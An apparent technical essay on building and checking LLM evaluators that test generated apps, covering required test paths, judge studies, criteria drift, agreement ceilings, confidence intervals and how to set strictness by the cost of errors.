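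A program should therefore compare the evaluator's entries with the harness's log of clicks, page loads and screenshots. The comparison can confirm that the evaluator reloaded a page, but not that it interpreted the resulting screenshot correctly, so a person still needs to check a sample.

### What Anthropic's evaluator found in a music program

Anthropic's browser-based music program shows what a tuned evaluator can find without sprint contracts. By then Rajasekaran had moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and dropped the sprints, so the evaluator tested the program only after the generator had built it, though the evaluator still had the planner's detailed specification. The run took about four hours and cost $124.

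In its first round of feedback, the evaluator praised the design but reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. The instruments had no knobs or drum pads, and the effects had no visual editors. In the second round, it found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound from the microphone. Users also couldn't split clips or resize them by dragging an edge.

These findings go beyond superficial testing, because an evaluator that only clicked the record button would have seen it respond and might have passed it. But the missing clip, instrument and effect controls were core features that the specification explicitly asked for, and an evaluator can find such gaps by checking the program against the specification item by item. That is easier than finding a bug that appears only after an unusual sequence of actions, which is the kind the tuned evaluator missed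 in deeply nested features of the game-making program. The evaluator also let through some unintuitive controls there.

Claude can't hear, so it was less useful for judging the music itself. Requiring it to follow a set path would not change that, though a program could at least check whether a recording is silent.

### When a list hides what it leaves out

An evaluator that follows a fixed path finds only the kinds of problem the path's author thought of, and it may take completing every step as proof that the app works. The figures above don't show how serious this is, because *WebTestBench* was designed to count only defects on the human checklist. Its results therefore leave out any defect that the checklist led an agent to overlook.

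*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* gives a reason to take the objection seriously. In its main experiment, judges checked whether an answer cited an internet standard that a later one had replaced. They always received the titles, dates and summaries of both documents. In some runs they also received a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half of the record's entries, so it listed some replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

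| Judge | Documents only | With the incomplete record | With the record and a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

All the judges caught fewer errors when the record was incomplete, even though they had the same documents throughout. There was a similar drop when the record stated only that "no replacement" was recorded, which was true. With the warning, three of the judges again caught most of the errors they had lost, but false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of 48 standards that were still in force, and Gemini to 6, while neither had objected to any when given the record without the warning.

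A software evaluator often receives similar records, such as a contract, a set of passing tests or the generator's summary of what it checked. If none of them mentions the shopping list, the evaluator may assume the list is fine. This experiment used documents, so it doesn't show that an agent with a browser would react the same way. But Claude Opus 5 did something similar with Focalboard when it trusted the existing tests over the empty sidebar it saw.

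These results are a reason to treat a required path as a minimum. The upload path reserves 15 actions for free exploration, and its prompt could add that the list is incomplete. A more expensive option is to run two evaluators, one that follows the path and one that explores without having seen it, and combine their findings. *GUITester* instead uses a planning module to probe for failures. When exploration or a user's complaint reveals a new kind of problem, the developer can add it to the path, which will otherwise gradually become the empty checklist that critics expect.

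### Prescribing the evaluator's route and grading the generator's

Required paths may seem to conflict with Anthropic's guide to evals, which warns against checking that an agent took specific steps in a specific order, because agents often find valid approaches the designer didn't anticipate. The guide recommends grading what the agent produced instead.

That advice suits a generator, because if the shopping list works, it doesn't matter whether the generator wrote the database or the page first. But an evaluator makes claims about the app, and some of those claims depend on particular actions. For example, "The photo survives a reload" has no support unless someone reloaded the page, so a developer who checks that the reload happened is checking the evidence for the verdict.

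The guide's warning still applies to how precisely the instructions specify a path. Requiring the evaluator to press the blue "Upload" button would rule out dragging the file onto the page, which is an equally good test. The evaluator should be free to choose how to create each situation and in what order, unless the order is part of the test, as when a reload has to follow an upload.

### Separating instructions from tools and budget

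None of these studies isolates the effect of instructions on how deeply an evaluator tests. The browser instruction in *SWEeper-Bench* changed which tool the agents used as well as how long they were supposed to keep looking. *GBQA* provided the design documents and the source code together. The harness also affected results in *SWEeper-Bench*, where GPT-5.6 Luna repaired between 35.0% and 42.5% of the bugs depending on which of five harnesses it ran in, a wider range than the browser instruction produced.

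A better experiment would keep the model, harness and grading standard fixed, and test the same apps under four prompts. The first would only ask for a verdict. The second would add a general request to test thoroughly and keep exploring. The third would list required paths for the app's features. The fourth would list equally long paths for another app's features, to show whether any long list makes the evaluator test more. Each prompt would run with and without a browser, and with a harness-enforced limit of 50 or 200 actions, giving 16 combinations.

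The people who write the paths must not know the defects, or the experiment would repeat the advantage that the written steps had in *SWEeper-Bench*. Some defects should lie outside the paths, to show whether a path distracts the evaluator from everything else. The set also needs apps without defects, to measure false alarms. For each defect, the researchers would read the log and record whether the evaluator reached the feature, triggered the failure and recognised it.

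If the required paths beat the general request with a limit of 50 actions but not with a limit of 200, they mainly save time. If they do better at both limits, they probably lead the evaluator to try things it would otherwise skip. If paths for the wrong app work just as well, the paths help only by keeping the evaluator testing for longer.

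## Whose judgement to match, and how to tell that tuning has worked

All the tests proposed so far need people to grade some builds, and an evaluator's measured accuracy depends on which people do it. Prithvi Rajasekaran tuned Anthropic's evaluators to his own preferences, while Nubank took the majority verdict of three analysts. A developer could also wait to see how well the released app works for users.

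### One expert, a panel or the users

Hamel Husain recommends relying on a single domain expert. The expert answers one yes-or-no question, whether the AI achieved the desired outcome, and writes a critique explaining each answer. Willison (2024), in a note on that advice, gives consistency as the reason for using one expert. With two, the evaluator's prompt could contain contradictory examples, such as one shopping list that fails for leaving out salt and another that passes without it.

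The drawback is that the evaluator also learns to overlook the same problems as the expert. If the expert never opens the recipe app on a phone, both may pass a list that runs off the edge of the screen, and their matching verdicts will count as agreement.

A panel reduces the effect of any one expert's mistakes. If three experts each give the right verdict on 85% of builds and make their mistakes independently, their majority verdict is right on about 94%. Experts with similar training tend to make similar mistakes, so the real gain is smaller. A vote also helps only if there is a right verdict. If two experts fail a build for leaving salt off the list and the third finds that fussy, the majority label is a fail and the disagreement is lost from the data.

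Users' experience is closest to what the developer cares about, but it arrives late and covers only the builds that shipped. Complaints can therefore reveal bad builds that the evaluator passed but not good builds that it failed, so a developer who tuned the evaluator on complaints alone would keep making it stricter. Users also rarely notice some serious defects, such as security holes.

For most products, I would be wary of using any of these alone.

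A sensible arrangement is to let one expert set the standard, have a second person grade a sample to reveal the expert's quirks, and add cases from user complaints as they come in.

### Standards that change during grading

Any of these graders may be subject to criteria drift, a term Shreya Shankar and colleagues introduced in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine people who had built products on language models use a tool called EvalGen. The researchers gave them 100 tweets and a GPT-3.5 prompt that picked out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each tweet and described each entity in a sentence.

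EvalGen suggested grading criteria and wrote several candidate checks for each, some as code and some as instructions to a model. Meanwhile, participants gave outputs a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen kept the checks that best matched these grades. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any answer with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

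Participants also meant different things by the same criterion. All of them wanted no hashtags in the output, but one wanted "#Nike" in a tweet to produce no entry for Nike at all, while another wanted the entry without the hash sign. EvalGen wrote the same check for both, and it matched only the second participant's grades.

This was a small study of single sessions, and most participants worked on a task the researchers had chosen, so some of the drift may have come from people working out what the task required. Shankar and colleagues doubted that standards would settle with more time, because participants were adapting their criteria to what the model produced. If they are right, a new generator that makes new kinds of mistakes can lead people to change a standard that seemed settled.

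Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured how much experts' ratings change when the work stays the same. In each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, 63 researchers at Duke University rated six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea from 0 to 10. The human-written idea was the same in both rounds, but the researchers didn't know an idea would be repeated.

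The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, which could be chance (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). Individual ratings moved much more, and their test-retest reliability was only 0.59 (1 means identical ratings). One researcher's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points to show clearly that their opinion had changed. The relative importance of qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly.

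Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an LLM evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second round. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the repeated idea's score rose by more. After subtracting each researcher's change on the repeated idea, the difference was −0.16 points (interval −0.77 to 0.45). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains from tuning were temporary. But the interval includes a gain of nearly half a point, and a correction based on one repeated idea per researcher is noisy. A change in the raters could account for the apparent gain, but the result does not rule out a benefit from tuning.

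A developer can mix about ten old builds into each new round of labelling without marking them as old. If the person labelling now fails builds that they used to pass, the old labels need correcting before anyone edits the evaluator's prompt.

### The ceiling on agreement

Disagreement among people limits how well any evaluator can match them. Suppose that on every build, 80% of qualified people would give one verdict and 20% the other. Two people chosen at random agree if both are in the majority or both in the minority, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. An evaluator that always gives the majority verdict agrees with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time, and no evaluator can do better. A developer who edits the prompt until the evaluator reaches 90% on that person's labels has fitted the prompt to that person's quirks.

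By the same arithmetic, an evaluator can agree with people more than they agree with each other, as GUIDE's judge did, without grading better than a careful person. If the target is one named expert, the limit on agreement is how reliably that expert repeats a verdict, which you can measure with the unmarked old builds.

People who give the same verdict may disagree about the reason. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), graders of a chatbot's answers kept different thresholds for "good enough" even after the researchers simplified the task. When graders gave one answer the same score, some objected that it was out of date, others that it was incomplete or off topic. An evaluator tuned only on the score could not learn which fault mattered.

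### Grading against divided labels

A majority vote treats a disputed build as having one right verdict. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) instead ask each rater for a response set, meaning every verdict the rater considers reasonable. For a recipe app that leaves salt off the shopping list, a rater could mark "pass", "fail" or both.

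Requiring a single verdict can mislead because people and models may choose differently when either verdict seems reasonable. Let P be the share of raters who would accept only a pass, B the share who would accept either verdict, and t the probability that a rater who accepts either will choose a pass. Leaving careless mistakes aside, the share who pass the build when they have to choose is

P + t·B

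Suppose 40% of people accept only a pass, 20% only a fail and 40% either. If people who accept either verdict usually pass the app, so that t is 0.9, 76% of all people pass it. An evaluator whose response sets over many runs have the same proportions, but for which t is 0.1, passes the app only 44% of the time. The developer might then loosen the evaluator's standard, although it finds the same verdicts reasonable as people do.

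The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen for their agreement with single verdicts performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. That figure is the worst case and concerns choosing between judges, so the benefit of response sets for tuning one evaluator's prompt is less certain.

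A developer could use a simpler version with three labellers. A build counts as bad if at least two of them accept only a fail, and as good if at least two accept only a pass. Any other build is open, and neither verdict on it counts as an error. The evaluator still has to return a pass or a fail on every build, so it can't avoid a decision. The developer should report the number of open builds, because a large number suggests that the rubric is vague.

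### Dividing the labelled builds

People should label all the builds before they see the evaluator's verdicts. The developer then divides the builds into a group that supplies worked failure cases for the prompt, a group for finding errors and comparing edits, and a held-out set. Builds made from the same request belong in the same group, because otherwise the held-out set may contain a near-copy of an example in the prompt.

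The developer runs the old and new prompts on the held-out set only after finishing the edits. Anyone who reads the held-out errors and then edits the prompt again needs new cases for the next test.

The running example's 100 builds give only rough estimates of the evaluator's accuracy. If 20 serve as examples, 40 guide the edits and 40 are held out, with the bad builds spread evenly, the held-out set has 12 bad builds and 28 good ones. An evaluator that catches 9 of the 12 bad builds has a catch rate of 75%, but the 95% interval runs from 47% to 91%. If it fails none of the 28 good builds, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 12%.

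### A rubric that improved the scores but not the verdicts

TruLens' *From Judge Scores to Evidence* followed this procedure in July 2026. TruLens is a software library for evaluating applications built on language models. The experiment used 72 news-article summaries that experts had rated for relevance, with 24 each for development, validation and the held-out test. No article appeared in more than one group. The judge was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and only its rubric changed.

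Under the first rubric, a summary was better if it captured more of the article's important information. On the development set, the judge put 13 of the 24 summaries in the top fifth of the scale, while the experts put seven there. The judge gave 0.8 out of 1 to a summary that repeated itself, and the experts gave it 0.17. The new rubric awarded up to six points for the central event, up to three for supporting context and one for staying focused. An earlier candidate rubric had failed on the validation set, where it improved the judge's calibration but lowered several measures of agreement.

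| Result on the 24 held-out summaries | First rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.127 | 0.103 |
| Rank correlation with the experts | 0.890 | 0.896 |
| Kappa, with a pass mark of 0.5 | 0.830 | 0.655 |
| Weak summaries failed, out of 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Good summaries failed, out of 13 | 0 | 0 |

The new scores were closer to the experts' on average, but the judge passed two more weak summaries, so the share it caught fell from 82% to 64%. The average improved because of the middling summaries, while the error on the weakest ones grew. A developer who looked only at average error would have adopted a more lenient judge.

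Two summaries are weak evidence either way. The interval for the first catch rate is 52% to 95%, and the interval for the second is 35% to 85%. A different pass mark might also suit the new scores better, but the developer would have to choose it on the validation set and test it on new cases.

### How little 30 failed builds can establish

The table gives 95% intervals for two observed catch rates, calculated with Wilson's formula.

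| Builds the person failed | Evaluator caught 40% | Evaluator caught 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25% to 58% | 42% to 75% |
| 100 | 31% to 50% | 50% to 69% |
| 300 | 35% to 46% | 54% to 65% |

If one evaluator catches 12 of 30 failed builds and another catches 18, their true catch rates could still be the same. Even an evaluator that catches all 30 could miss about 11% of failed builds in the long run.

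Testing both prompts on the same 30 builds gives a sharper comparison, because only the builds on which the verdicts differ matter. Suppose the count rises from 12 to 18. If the new prompt catches six extra builds and loses none, the edit probably helped, because six changes would all go the same way only about 3% of the time if the edit made no difference. If the new prompt catches eight extra builds but loses two, the evidence is weaker, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

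Thirty cases are still useful for finding errors. A developer can see from one log that the evaluator never reloads the page, and can fix that without computing a confidence interval.

### Repeated runs

Verdicts can change even when the prompt stays the same. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges scored each response ten times with some randomness allowed, and at least one score in five differed from the judge's most frequent score for that response. Pass/fail verdicts may vary less than scores, but an agent that clicks through an app has more opportunities to vary because it can take a different route each time.

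The developer should therefore run the evaluator several times on each held-out build and report how many builds got mixed verdicts as well as the average rates. Repeated runs show how stable the evaluator is on those builds but give little evidence of how it would do on different ones, so five runs of 30 builds don't amount to 150 independent cases.

Combining runs can improve the verdicts or make them worse. If the evaluator catches a certain defect in 80% of runs, a majority vote over three independent runs catches it 90% of the time. If it catches the defect in only 20% of runs, the vote catches it 10% of the time. Failing the build whenever at least one of the three runs reports a failure raises the 20% to 49%, but it also raises a 5% false alarm rate to 14%.

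### Evaluators that become too strict

Telling an evaluator to be harsh can make it stricter than the human standard. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (December 2025) shows how far a strict judge can diverge from an expert. For each of 100 machine-learning research goals, three experts graded two plans, one from a language model and one from the same model after further training. The experts and three LLM judges decided whether each plan satisfied each rubric item. The rates below treat the experts' majority verdict as correct, and each range covers both sets of plans.

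| Judge | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89–91% | 51–55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96–98% | 66–69% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 95–98% | 71–78% |

The judges missed very few of the faults that experts found, but they rejected at least half of what experts accepted. The researchers attribute the gap to partly satisfied items, which the experts tended to accept as long as the plan addressed them. Whether the judges were too strict or the experts too generous depends on the standard the developer wants.

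A strict evaluator can still judge well. GPT-5 Thinking rejected more acceptable items than any other model, yet it agreed with the experts most often, 75% of the time, on which of two plans was better overall.

The study also shows that correcting an evaluator's leniency can make it too strict. The small model that graded plans during training was too lenient until the researchers told it to list weaknesses first. That brought it closer to larger judges such as Claude Sonnet 4, but Claude was itself much stricter than the experts. An evaluator tuned to match a stricter model therefore still needs to be checked against human judgement.

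Agents that look for bugs in software, rather than problems in research plans, also raise many false alarms, as GPT-5.1 did in *WebTestBench*. An agent that reviews submitted code has a different task, so its false-alarm rate could be higher or lower.

Suppose the developer of the recipe app tells the evaluator to assume that every build is broken. It now catches 29 of the 30 bad builds, up from 12, but also fails 42 of the 70 good ones. Of the 71 builds it sends back, 59% are good, and the generator may break some of those while trying to repair them. A held-out set needs enough good builds, including odd-looking ones, to show how often the evaluator fails good work.

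### Setting strictness by the cost of errors

Whether the harsh evaluator is an improvement depends on what each error costs. Let M be the cost of passing a bad build and F the cost of failing a good one. With a share x of bad builds, catch rate c and false alarm rate f, the average cost of errors per build is

x(1 − c)M + (1 − x)fF

On the 100 builds, the lenient evaluator's errors add up to 18M, and the harsh one's to M + 42F. The harsh evaluator is better if M is more than about 2.5 times F. M is probably that large for a defect that deletes people's recipes, since a false alarm only leads to another round of repairs, but probably not for uneven spacing.

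The right strictness can therefore differ between criteria in one rubric. A participant in *Who Validates the Validators?* wanted to set a separate limit on false alarms for each criterion, because some "must absolutely pass" and others can fail. The right strictness also depends on where the evaluator runs. Shankar and colleagues point out that a check that runs before each output reaches the user should raise few false alarms, since each one may trigger another run of the model and delay the output.

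False alarms can add more work to a repair loop than they first appear to. If the evaluator fails a good build by chance in a quarter of reviews, the build needs 1.3 reviews on average to pass. But if the evaluator fails it every time for the same mistaken reason, the loop never ends unless the harness limits the number of rounds.

The choice between evaluators also depends on the share of bad builds. If a better generator lowers that share from 30% to 5% and the evaluators' rates stay the same, M has to be about 20 times F before the harsh evaluator is worth using.

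### Retesting when a model changes

After Rajasekaran moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, his evaluator was worth its cost only on harder tasks, because a better generator makes fewer mistakes for the evaluator to catch. If 30 of 100 builds are bad, an evaluator that catches 80% of bad builds stops 24. If only three are bad, it stops two or three, and testing all 100 costs the same.

Rajasekaran's first attempt to simplify the harness removed too much at once. The results got worse, and he couldn't tell which parts had mattered, so he began removing one component at a time. Anthropic writes that every component "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". For example, Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it neared what it took to be its context limit, so an earlier harness regularly restarted it with a clean context. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so Rajasekaran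 removed the restarts. Corrections in an evaluator's prompt can also become unnecessary with a newer model, or start causing false alarms.

His account ends with Opus 4.6, but results for newer models suggest that evaluators are still useful on hard tasks. The best agent in *SWEeper-Bench* failed to find and repair 41% of the bugs.

Changing the evaluator and changing the generator require different tests. Stored builds with human labels are enough to test a new evaluator model, which may interpret the same prompt differently. They can't be used to test how well the evaluator will judge a new generator's builds, because they contain only the old generator's mistakes, so people have to label a sample of the new builds.

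If the generator and evaluator models change at the same time, as they did in Rajasekaran's harness, the developer can use the stored builds to separate the effects. Suppose the evaluator used to fail 30% of builds and now fails 15%. If the new evaluator model fails the same stored builds as the old one, the generator has probably improved or begun making mistakes that the evaluator misses, and the developer can tell which from the newly labelled sample. If the new evaluator model passes stored builds that the old one failed, the evaluator has become more lenient.

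When a generator revises its work in response to the evaluator, the relationship between the two can also change, even if neither model does. *EPC* (2026), a protocol for measuring this effect, warns that even a well-calibrated evaluator can pull an agent towards its own preferences over repeated rounds. The new sample should therefore include both first drafts and builds the generator has revised on the evaluator's advice.
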